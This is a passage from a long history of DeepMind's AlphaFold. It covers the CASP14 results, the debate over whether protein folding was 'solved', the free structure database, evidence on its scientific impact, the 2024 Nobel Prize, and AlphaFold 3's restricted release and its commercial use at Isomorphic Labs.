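CASP announced the results of its 14th round on 30 November 2020. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The group led by David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, came second.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Official ranking score | 244.0 | 90.8 (Baker's group) |
| Median error along the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å (next best method) |
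| Average GDT on the 38 most difficult domains | 84.6 | 66.5 (best model from any other group) |

The ranking score, listed in CASP's *TS Analysis*, adds up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each prediction was above the average of all groups. AlphaFold was 2.65 standard deviations above average on a typical domain and Baker's group 0.99, but this doesn't mean that AlphaFold was 2.7 times as accurate. The GDT figures give a better idea of the difference in quality. The comparison in the last row puts AlphaFold at a disadvantage, because it compares one team with the best result from any other group on each domain.

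The 0.96 Å figure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein's residues. Across all residues, DeepMind reported an average error of about 1.6 Å.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had also competed at CASP, thought it possible but unlikely that the targets had been unusually easy. DeepMind later tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relatives in it. The median error was 1.46 Å, worse than at CASP but much better than any rival had achieved there. This makes it even less likely that easy targets explain the CASP result.

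DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention, and *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists the interventions. The most elaborate was for an enzyme of 2,180 residues, parts of which came out unfolded or collapsed. The team predicted the sections separately and used them as templates for the whole, which raised the average GDT of the enzyme's domains from 76.7 to 85.4. It then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version scored 86.5 without intervention. Almost all the other predictions had been automatic, so the interventions do little to weaken the result.

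Some of the remaining disagreement came from errors in the experiments. For one small protein, AlphaFold got a very low GDT, but the best predictions matched the raw laboratory data better than the official structure did. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had tried for ten years to work out a structure from his X-ray data, and AlphaFold's prediction let him do it in half an hour.

### Whether the problem was solved

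DeepMind announced the result in a 2020 post, *AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology*, which credited this verdict to CASP's organisers. MIT Technology Review reported the news to the public under the headline *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

The organisers were more careful. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), Andriy Kryshtafovych said the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". People often attribute the words "largely solved" to his colleague Moult, as Scientific American did again in 2026. Moult's own comment in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a reprint from Nature, was "In some sense the problem is solved." A year later both men signed the organisers'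 overview, which called the problem "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins".

Critics objected first that AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that the demand for a folding pathway comes from a mistaken argument by Levinthal, who reasoned that a protein could never find its shape among so many possible ones without following a specific pathway. But a protein's energy falls steadily as it folds, which is enough to guide it, and scientists have designed many new proteins without planning a pathway for them, and these fold properly.

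This is a good answer to Levinthal, but it doesn't explain how a given protein folds, how quickly, or why it sometimes misfolds, as happens in Alzheimer's disease. The critics were right about folding as a process, because AlphaFold's intermediate structures don't explain it either. In those structures, the residues all start at a single point and move as separate pieces, which doesn't happen in a real protein chain.

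Critics also complained that AlphaFold needs the sequences of related proteins, whereas a real protein folds without them. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that above about 100, more sequences hardly help. The CASP14 targets showed no such drop, and AlphaFold predicted some proteins well with very few related sequences. For ORF8, the team could find only 24 sequences, but after some extra work by hand AlphaFold scored 87.0, while the next best model scored 42.9. The weakness is real for proteins with few known relatives, but most users would care more about having the right structure than about how AlphaFold predicted it.

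AlphaFold barely needs a similar protein in the PDB to make a prediction, since its scores were only slightly lower for proteins with no known relatives there. CASP's organisers concluded that it was doing more than matching patterns. But it learned everything from the PDB, and Jumper and colleagues write that it gives the structure most likely to appear there. For example, it placed the atoms around a zinc ion correctly even though its input did not include the zinc, presumably because proteins with such sequences nearly always hold zinc in the PDB. For the same reason, it would be unwise to trust its predictions for conditions that the PDB hardly covers.

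Many proteins also change shape as they work. LmrP pumps substances out of a bacterium by opening first to one side of the cell membrane and then to the other. AlphaFold's five predictions for it were nearly identical and showed only one of these states. Researchers got the other by cutting the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30 and supplying templates in the desired shape, which required knowing in advance that a second state existed. Some proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. A low pLDDT is often a useful warning of such a stretch, but it doesn't describe how the stretch moves.

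Most proteins work in groups, but CASP14's main targets were single proteins or parts of them. One of AlphaFold's worst results was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail bacteria swim with. There, 52 copies of this piece lock together, and each one's shape depends on its neighbours. CASP had not told the teams about the neighbours, so this was hardly a fair test, but biologists often face the same situation. In CASP's separate ranking for complexes, an entry from Baker's group came first and AlphaFold was not in the top three. DeepMind took on complexes more fully with AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

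"Solved" was therefore accurate for the final shape of a single protein that has one stable shape and enough known relatives. CASP had tested predictions of this kind since 1994, and few people had expected a solution so soon. DeepMind's announcement defined the folding problem as finding "what shapes proteins fold into", and by that definition its headline was fair. DeepMind also said that complexes remained to be understood. Readers who saw only "protein folding" and "solved" would have thought that DeepMind had solved much more. In *Nature*, the team narrowed the wording to the "structure prediction component" of the folding problem, much as "domains" had become "games" in the AlphaZero papers.

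### What AlphaFold was built on

Every structure in AlphaFold's training data came from a laboratory. If each of the 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank had cost $50,000, the total would be $8.5 billion, several times what DeepMind had ever spent. Much of the funding was public, and the archive was free to use.

The evolutionary clue was also much older than AlphaFold. Researchers first proposed in 1994 that sequences could reveal which residues touch, and CASP began testing the idea in 1996. From 2000 to 2014 the best methods stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy on their highest-confidence contact predictions. Better statistics raised this to just under 50 per cent in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70 per cent in 2018. Debora Marks's group at Harvard did some of the groundwork. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that DeepMind built its 2018 entry directly on methods from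 the CASP community, and they credit DeepMind with important new ideas in 2020.

The CASP organisers also asked why a company had succeeded first. DeepMind had unmatched expertise in deep learning and a bigger team than a typical university group. Its computing power may also have helped, though they thought this unclear, and the final training run was small. The other CASP participants together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but they were divided among competing groups, which the organisers blamed partly on how the United States funds research. This is unusually good evidence for putting one large team on one problem, since it comes from scientists who had spent decades working in separate groups.

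### RoseTTAFold and the release of the code

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference on 1 December 2020 but only outlined the method. CASP expects speakers to give as much detail as a published paper would, and its organisers later wrote that DeepMind had not done so. The organisers could not require DeepMind to share its code. DeepMind promised a paper and said it was exploring how to give other scientists access, but did not name a date.

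Rather than wait, Baker's group used the outline and its own experience to build RoseTTAFold. Like AlphaFold 2, the network starts from an alignment and passes information back and forth between the sequences, the pairs of residues and the emerging structure. In June 2021 the group posted a paper online and opened a server that any biologist could use. Kryshtafovych and colleagues described RoseTTAFold's accuracy as similar to AlphaFold's. RoseTTAFold could also predict some complexes directly, which AlphaFold 2 had not been designed to do.

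Within days, Hassabis announced that DeepMind's paper was under review and that the code would be released with it. DeepMind published both on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared in *Science*. RoseTTAFold may have influenced how openly and how soon DeepMind released the code, because DeepMind had much less to gain from secrecy once a university had a free program that was nearly as good. But it cannot have prompted DeepMind's paper, which *Nature* had received on 11 May.

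AlphaFold 2 remained the most accurate program for some time. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that in automated comparisons on the 2022 CASP targets, it had a mean GDT score of 73, compared with 61.6 for the second-placed program, ESMFold. ESMFold beat RoseTTAFold on over 80 per cent of proteins. But outsiders had come close to DeepMind's most important result in only about seven months, with little more to go on than a conference talk. A week after releasing the code, DeepMind also began giving away the predicted structures.

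## The free structure database and the 2024 Nobel Prize

The AlphaFold database opened on 22 July 2021. DeepMind had run AlphaFold 2 on nearly every human protein and on the proteins of 20 other much-studied species, including the mouse and the bacterium *E. coli*, and anyone could download the predicted structures for free. The database had grown to more than 200 million structures by October 2024, when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

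### 200 million structures

DeepMind announced about 350,000 structures at the launch. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) put the number at 365,000 in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. DeepMind added 560,000 in December 2021 and took the total past 200 million in July 2022. Laboratories had needed about 50 years to measure the structures of some 130,000 distinct proteins.

The European Bioinformatics Institute, near Cambridge, hosts the database, and DeepMind supplied the predictions. The institute is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a research organisation funded by more than 20 governments, and biologists already relied on the institute's other databases. Because of this arrangement, the database did not depend entirely on Google's continued interest, and it was still online when the press reported the break-up of the AlphaFold team in 2026.

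The database's licence, Creative Commons CC BY 4.0, lets anyone, including drug companies, copy and reuse the structures as long as they credit the source. DeepMind was more cautious with the trained network, and for the first six months it licensed the weights only for non-commercial use. A company could look up a human protein for free but could not run DeepMind's version of AlphaFold on a protein of its own until DeepMind lifted the restriction in January 2022.

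The database does not cover every known protein, though people often say it does. It leaves out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, most of those with more than 2,700, and proteins from viruses. Hill and Stein say DeepMind and its partner omitted the viral proteins for safety reasons.

The size of the collection is also a poor measure of its value, because biologists study very few proteins closely. Swiss-Prot, a list of about 570,000 proteins of particular interest, links each protein to the research about it. Hill and Stein found that only 14 per cent of these proteins had any linked paper from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that report structures. If biologists neglect most of the proteins on this list, they will probably never look at most of the other 200 million. Measuring one structure can cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion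 to measure, but nobody would have paid to measure them all.

### The decision to charge nothing

Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free "had reportedly caused friction inside Google", according to Scientific American, because AlphaFold brought the company prestige but little direct revenue. The evidence is thin, as it consists of one sentence that has no named source, doesn't identify anyone who objected and doesn't estimate what Google lost. The magazine added the sentence to an article in August 2026, in the week Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive.

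Friction would not be surprising, though, because Alphabet was paying all of DeepMind's costs and AlphaFold was the lab's first famous project that outside companies would clearly have paid to use.

Google probably gave up less than it might seem by making the database free. David Baker's group had put its free rival, RoseTTAFold, online a month earlier. DeepMind had also released its own code, so others could eventually compute the structures themselves. To sell the predictions, DeepMind would have had to keep the program secret too, which would have lost it much of the scientific credit. Alphabet still had the team's experience, and in November 2021 it announced Isomorphic Labs, a company that would use that experience to design drugs.

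### How far to trust a confident prediction

AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score, pLDDT, which DeepMind had shown to be accurate on average. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test, comparing predictions for 102 proteins directly with electron density maps. These maps, produced by X-ray experiments, are three-dimensional pictures of where a protein's electrons are, and crystallographers fit atomic models to them. The team had computed the maps with AlphaFold's help and without looking at the published models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

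The published models matched the maps better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 versus 0.56. The team also measured how far each predicted residue was from its position in the published model.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

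When laboratories crystallise the same protein in two different ways, the measured positions of its residues also differ, by a median of 0.3 Å, which is half the error of AlphaFold's most confident predictions. Much of AlphaFold's extra error came from a gradual bending of the whole structure, or from large parts of it being at slightly the wrong angle. After researchers corrected for this, the typical prediction was as close to the published model as two crystal structures are to each other.

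That correction does not help with the side chains. Among residues that AlphaFold placed with at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent had side chains in a different position from the published model, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. The team then checked the 733 residues that the original papers had discussed by name, mostly because they matter to the protein's function. AlphaFold got 53 of them, or 7 per cent, clearly wrong.

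How much AlphaFold's errors matter depends on how the structure is used. A biologist who wants to guess a protein's function from its overall shape can ignore an error of 0.6 Å, but a chemist designing a molecule to fit a small pocket may fail because of one misplaced side chain. The predictions also leave out any drug or metal that changes the pocket's shape when it binds. Coverage varies between organisms too, with AlphaFold placing 73 per cent of the residues in *E. coli* proteins with very high confidence but only 36 per cent of those in human proteins, many of which have long stretches without a fixed shape.

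### Users and citations

According to the Nobel press release of October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. Such a count includes students who looked up a single protein once, and it does not measure what users discovered.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that more than 35,000 papers had cited AlphaFold and that more than 200,000 had incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The larger figure matches one in *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. *AI in Science* traced citations outwards from three core AlphaFold papers and found nearly 41,000 papers that cite these directly, of which 68 per cent, or about 28,000, cite AlphaFold for its methods. Most of the 200,000 must therefore cite AlphaFold only indirectly, through other papers, and the researchers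 who wrote them may never have opened a predicted structure. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that their approach probably overestimates day-to-day use.

The total number of papers linked to AlphaFold is also uncertain. Their summary gives 550,000, but their detailed findings list 640,000 indirectly linked papers alone. Few of the directly linked papers were clinical research. By March 2025, 267 clinical articles and 607 patents had directly cited the core AlphaFold papers.

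### Whether AlphaFold made biologists more productive

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also tried to measure what scientists gained from AlphaFold. Google DeepMind supported the work, as the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges, though its own publicity calls the study independent. The researchers compared people who built on AlphaFold with people doing ordinary structural biology. They made the same comparison for other highly cited advances of the period, some using AI and some not, to see whether AlphaFold was unusual. They also matched individual scientists with others whose earlier careers looked similar.

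Scientists who built on AlphaFold deposited measured structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) at a rate 45 to 49 per cent above the baseline, a larger increase than for scientists who built on the other advances. Those who built on AlphaFold published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Papers building on AlphaFold received 28.9 per cent more citations than ordinary ones, but the increase was roughly the same for papers building on the other advances. The results for patents were similar.

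None of this proves that AlphaFold caused the difference. Better-funded or more energetic scientists may have adopted it sooner, and matching on past careers only partly corrects for this. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu that found highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein avoided having to compare adopters with other scientists by counting all the structures that laboratories deposited. The rate hardly changed after July 2021, and the leading journals published measured structures as often as before. This could still be consistent with a rise of 45 per cent or more among adopters, because papers that cite AlphaFold accounted for only about a fifth of new structures in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised those scientists' output by 45 per cent, the world total would have been only about 7 per cent higher, which is hard to see in noisy quarterly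 counts. AlphaFold did not cause a large increase in measured structures, but it may have caused a modest one.

AlphaFold changed how crystallographers work. An X-ray detector records the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase, the relative timing of the waves, which is needed to calculate the positions of the atoms. Crystallographers usually solve this by molecular replacement, which borrows approximate phases from a similar structure that is already known. Before AlphaFold, this method worked for just under half of the proteins with no relative in the Protein Data Bank. Afterwards the share was about 70 per cent, because a predicted structure could stand in for the missing relative. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind employees, describes cases in which AlphaFold's models worked after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

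By early 2024, more than half of the crystallographers who used molecular replacement on a protein with no close relative of known structure, and who reported a starting model, had started from an AlphaFold prediction. This is the best evidence of practical use in any of these studies, because crystallographers usually report their starting model when they deposit a structure.

### Whether it changed what biologists study

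Hill and Stein used the sudden release of the predictions as a natural experiment. About 8 per cent of Swiss-Prot proteins already had a measured structure in July 2021, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. The others had no measured structure. If the database affected research, work on these proteins should have grown faster than work on those with known structures.

The solved proteins had between 9 and 18 times as many papers to begin with, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth:

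effect = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

Suppose papers per solved protein rise from 10 to 11 and papers per unsolved protein rise from 1 to 1.34. The effect is then 1.34 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or 22 per cent. Hill and Stein estimated the actual effect at 16 to 25 per cent for the years after the release, and 35 to 40 per cent for 2024 alone. The two kinds of protein had followed similar trends before 2021, which supports the comparison. The estimate fell to between 7 and 17 per cent when they also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distant relative had a measured structure.

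These figures are relative, so they could reflect either extra research or research that moved away from the solved proteins. Hill and Stein describe the result as a change of direction, which is the safer reading.

The citations are harder to explain, because by 2024 only about 2 per cent of the papers cited any of the core AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50 per cent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused the change, but it was still only about 3 per cent. If AlphaFold had increased research on unsolved proteins by 35 per cent, it would account for roughly a quarter of the papers on them, most of which evidently did not cite it. Biologists may use the database without citing it, as Hill and Stein suggest, or something else may also have drawn them to these proteins.

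Early drug research shows no comparable change. Hill and Stein used the public database ChEMBL to count laboratory tests of whether small molecules act on a given protein, and found no significant increase for the unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies do much of this work without publishing it. Hill and Stein suspect that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project, because researchers first have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. That work may be under way, since papers linking the unsolved proteins to diseases had increased by 2024.

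### How sperm recognise an egg

Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. It had shown that Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, was essential, but did not know how Bouncer recognised the sperm. Using AlphaFold, the team hypothesised that three sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer binds. One of the three, Tmem81, had no measured structure and no known role in reproduction.

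The team then tested the idea and found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. *Cell* published the work in 2024. AlphaFold supplied a good candidate from thousands of possible ones, and the experiments confirmed it. Citation counts give this paper the same weight as one that only mentions AlphaFold in its introduction.

### The prize of October 2024

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the chemistry prize on 9 October 2024. Half went to David Baker "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". Heiner Linke, the committee chair, described their half as fulfilling "a 50-year-old dream" (Rottinghaus, 2024, *Nobel for ‘breakthrough in biochemistry’*).

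Protein design is structure prediction in reverse. The designer chooses a shape and looks for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024) dates Baker's breakthrough to 2003, when his group made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature. X-ray crystallography confirmed the intended shape, down to the side chains. Baker's group later designed enzymes and particles that assemble themselves like the shell of a virus. The committee thinks design was ahead of prediction for years because designers can choose regular, idealised shapes, while natural proteins are often irregular.

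The committee called AlphaFold 2 "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". It also rejected the idea that the program merely recognises patterns, because a typical protein could fold into vastly more shapes than the PDB contains. It wrote that AlphaFold has probably learned something close to the energy that physical forces give to each arrangement of atoms. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not explain very well why AlphaFold predicts the shape of zinc-binding sites correctly without being given the zinc, since many real sites would lose their shape without it.

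A day earlier, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the physics prize for early work on neural networks. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) pointed out that this is the kind of AI behind AlphaFold. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years, until 2023, so three of that week's laureates were current or former Google employees. Some physicists asked whether neural networks were physics. The chemistry award had a clearer precedent, since work on protein structures had first won that prize in 1962.

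### Too soon, too few people, and a company

The prize came little more than three years after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, whereas Baker had waited 21 years after Top7. Hill and Stein call it unusually early, and the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings also remarked on how new the research was. A long wait protects the committee from honouring a result that later proves wrong or unimportant. AlphaFold was unlikely to prove wrong, because CASP had tested it blind and researchers around the world had since run the code. Its importance was harder to judge, because although biologists were already using it widely in 2024, its effect on medicine was mostly a hope, and remained so in the data that Hill and Stein examined two years later.

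The choice of winners is more debatable. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors and lists 19 of them, including both laureates, as having contributed equally. Nobel rules allow no more than three winners, and Baker was one. There is a case for both DeepMind laureates, since Jumper led the team and Hassabis chose the problem and kept funding the work after the first version had reached its limits. But the committee credits AlphaFold 2 with "a multitude of new inventions", which are more likely to have come from a team than from two people. The committee also passed over the founders of CASP, without whom nobody could have been sure that AlphaFold worked, and the scientists who first inferred contacts between residues from evolutionary data.

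The public data raise a similar problem on a larger scale. *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology*, a review of a neighbouring field, stresses that AlphaFold was the culmination of decades of effort. The Nobel committee also wrote that the progress would not have been possible without the structural biologists who filled the archive, but it could acknowledge them only in its report because the science prizes go to individuals. Some of them had won Nobel Prizes for particular structures, but most of the thousands of depositors have had no comparable recognition.

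Company scientists had won the chemistry prize before, among them Irving Langmuir of General Electric in 1932 and Koichi Tanaka of the instrument maker Shimadzu in 2002. AlphaFold caused concern because a company had turned a public archive into a program it owned and could have kept secret. DeepMind largely answered that concern for AlphaFold 2 by publishing the code, a decision that the committee wrote had "decisively contributed" to the program's impact. The free release reportedly annoyed people at Google, but it helped the company win its most prestigious scientific honour.

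### What the prize did for DeepMind

The prize was a judgement from outside the AI industry, made by chemists who had nothing to gain from DeepMind's success. It also rewarded the choice of a famous problem, since an equally clever solution to an obscure one would have had a much poorer chance. The committee quoted the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan's phrase "50-year-old grand challenge in biology", which DeepMind had used in the headline of its 2020 announcement.

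The prize's effect inside Google is harder to find. Hassabis took charge of the merged Google DeepMind in April 2023, eighteen months before the prize, so the prize cannot explain his promotion, although AlphaFold itself may have helped. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described him as a Nobel laureate whom many people trusted as a steward of Google's ambitions, and said he had near-legendary status in the company. But he had been famous since AlphaGo, and the article does not separate the prize from the rest of his reputation.

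If the prize strengthened Hassabis's position, the effect did not last. He stepped down as chief executive less than two years after the ceremony in Stockholm, and an engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him for some time before that. Some employees told Axios they saw the change as a further loss of influence for the lab. Google denied that power was moving from London to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

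A Nobel Prize presumably attracts young scientists too, but DeepMind has published no figures on applications before and after it. The prize did not prevent Jumper from leaving for Anthropic in 2026. The committee honoured a narrow system for solving one problem in chemistry and did not assess DeepMind's claim to be on the way to AGI.

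## AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

In 2021, three years before the Nobel Prize, Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a London company that designs drugs with AI, to try to build a business on AlphaFold. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 together. By November 2026, investors had put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic, but it had not yet tested a drug in humans.

### From a protein's shape to a drug

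Most drugs are small molecules that stick to a protein and change what it does. Researchers start by choosing a target, a protein whose activity affects a disease. A protein's structure doesn't show whether it is a good target. Next they look for a pocket on the target where a small molecule (a ligand) could fit. AlphaFold 2 can help them find pockets, but some change shape when the ligand arrives, and a few open only then.

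The ligand also has to bind tightly. Chemists describe its binding affinity with the dissociation constant K, the concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. A smaller K means tighter binding. It corresponds to an energy:

ΔG = RT ln K

R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. If a molecule binds ten times more tightly, its binding free energy therefore differs by 0.59 × ln 10, or about 1.4 kilocalories per mole. This small difference remains after many larger effects, such as gaining contacts with the protein and losing contacts with water, partly cancel out. Even a perfect structure of the ligand in its pocket therefore doesn't give the binding free energy.

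A molecule must do more than bind well to become a medicine. It has to dissolve, resist breakdown by the liver, reach the right tissue and avoid binding to other proteins, and a change that improves one of these properties often worsens another. In this preclinical work, chemists may make and test thousands of variants before they choose a candidate for safety tests in animals.

Trials in people usually have three phases. Doctors first look for a safe dose in a small group, then for signs of benefit in patients, and finally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market, mostly because they do too little good or too much harm. Better predictions of structures and binding affinities can shorten the search for a candidate, but they help much less with choosing the right target, and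 drugs often fail in patients because the target was wrong.

### Who owns and runs Isomorphic

Hassabis founded Isomorphic and was still its chief executive in November 2026, after giving up the same post at Google DeepMind. Its president is Max Jaderberg, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind and then led Isomorphic's AI research from the start. Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that he would succeed Colin Murdoch on 1 January 2026. The company also has offices in Lausanne and in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

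Isomorphic Labs is a separate company under Alphabet, though journalists usually call it a DeepMind spinout. Its undated *Cookie Policy* calls it a "wholly owned subsidiary" of Alphabet, while its later *Cookie Notice* (2025) says only that it is "an Alphabet, Inc. company and an affiliate of Google". The new wording is consistent with outside investors arriving in March 2025, but the later notice doesn't give the size of Alphabet's stake.

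Alphabet had refused to let DeepMind become independent, but it let Hassabis bring outside shareholders into Isomorphic. A drug company was easier to share because it needed a lot of money for trials and selling part of it did not put Google's access to AGI at risk.

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs remained close. The Nature paper on AlphaFold 3 lists core contributors from both, and Hassabis and Jaderberg are among its last authors. Hassabis was running both organisations, and publishing AlphaFold 3 in full would earn DeepMind scientific credit but lose Isomorphic part of its commercial lead.

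### How AlphaFold 3 works

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the system on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 3 extends AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures, by predicting the joint structure of a complex that may also contain DNA, RNA, ions, chemically modified residues and small molecules such as drugs. The user enters the sequences and chemical formulas, and the program returns a position for every atom except hydrogen.

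AlphaFold 2 built structures from rigid pieces and side-chain angles that its programmers defined in advance for each of the 20 standard amino acids. This method could not easily handle drugs, which can have almost any arrangement of atoms and so have no standard list of pieces and angles.

AlphaFold 3 instead uses a diffusion module that works directly on atomic coordinates. Image generators rely on the same technique. Training shifts every atom in a measured structure by a random amount, and the network estimates the atoms' original positions. Small shifts require it to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths, while very large shifts require it to learn how the parts of a complex fit together.

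The program starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the network also uses what an earlier part of the program has computed about the sequences and every pair of components. That earlier part is simpler than AlphaFold 2's. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that a module called the Pairformer replaces the Evoformer. It concentrates on the table of pairs, and the alignment of related sequences has a smaller role. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* notes that the new design also removed the need for special penalties to enforce correct chemistry.

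Because the starting positions are random, a second run can give a different structure, so users typically generate several and keep the one the program rates highest. Diffusion also introduced a new kind of error, in which the network can produce a neat-looking structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. The team reduced this by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data, since they usually show such stretches as long, loose ribbons.

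### The protein–ligand test

The main test for drug design was PoseBusters, a set of 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule. A prediction counts as correct if the small molecule's root mean square deviation (RMSD) from its measured position is under 2 Å when the predicted and measured protein pockets are lined up. RMSD is the square root of the average squared error in the atoms' positions. If three atoms of a four-atom molecule are 1 Å off and the fourth is 3 Å off, the RMSD is √(12/4), or about 1.7 Å, so the prediction passes.

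AlphaFold 3, starting from the protein's sequence, passed on about 76 per cent of the complexes. Vina, a widely used conventional docking program, passed on about 52 per cent, even though it started from the protein's measured structure, already in the right shape to hold the ligand. But 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions on this test contained a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, an error that can turn a drug into a different substance.

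Later tests showed that AlphaFold 3 was weaker on complexes unlike those in its training data. The Runs N' Poses benchmark groups complexes by how closely they resemble the training data. In the least familiar group, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on only 23.3 per cent, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. This figure is a better guide to AlphaFold 3's value to drug companies than the 76 per cent average, because they most want help with new targets and new kinds of molecule.

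### A paper without code

DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code with the paper, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only a website. Visitors could run a limited number of non-commercial predictions a day. They had to pick small molecules from a short list of common ones, so chemists could not use it on new drug candidates, the application that mattered to Isomorphic.

Biologists objected at once. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, recalled emails circulating within an hour of publication and colleagues writing of the paper's claims, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." She and other scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*, which over 1,000 people eventually signed. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had peer reviewed the paper. According to the letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack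 of code availability* (2024), he had not received the code "despite repeated requests".

*Nature* and DeepMind gave different reasons for the exception. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* says that the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns, which DeepMind had never explicitly done. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that DeepMind said a web server balanced access for researchers against the protection of commercial interests. The website's rules support DeepMind's account, since a short list of permitted molecules protects a drug-design business very well.

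Within about a week, after more than 500 people had signed, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the program to academics within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. That day, Tom (2024) told a software mailing list that approval took two or three days.

Through the letter, university scientists won nearly everything they had asked for, but drug companies got nothing, and Isomorphic kept its advantage over them. DeepMind had lifted AlphaFold 2's ban on commercial use after six months. The difference between that release and AlphaFold 3's is the clearest case of Isomorphic's interests limiting what DeepMind gave away.

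### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

The restrictions protected Isomorphic's lead only for a while, because the paper described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September 2024, two months before DeepMind released its own code. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, followed with Protenix in January 2025 and released its successor, Protenix-v1, in February 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance called Protenix-v1 the first open-source model to beat AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests while having the same training-data cutoff, a similar size and the same amount of computing per prediction.

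In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2 with its weights. It predicts both structure and binding affinity, while AlphaFold 3 predicts structure but not affinity. Companies that DeepMind had barred from using its model could therefore use a similar tool within months of AlphaFold 3's release, and a better one for some purposes after about a year.

### IsoDDE

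On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. IsoDDE, short for Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, is a set of models for several early steps in drug design. They predict how molecules fit together, how tightly they bind, and where a protein might have a pocket. In its announcement, the company conceded that understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for designing drugs on a computer.

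The table gives the main results, as Clinical Laboratory International lists them.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
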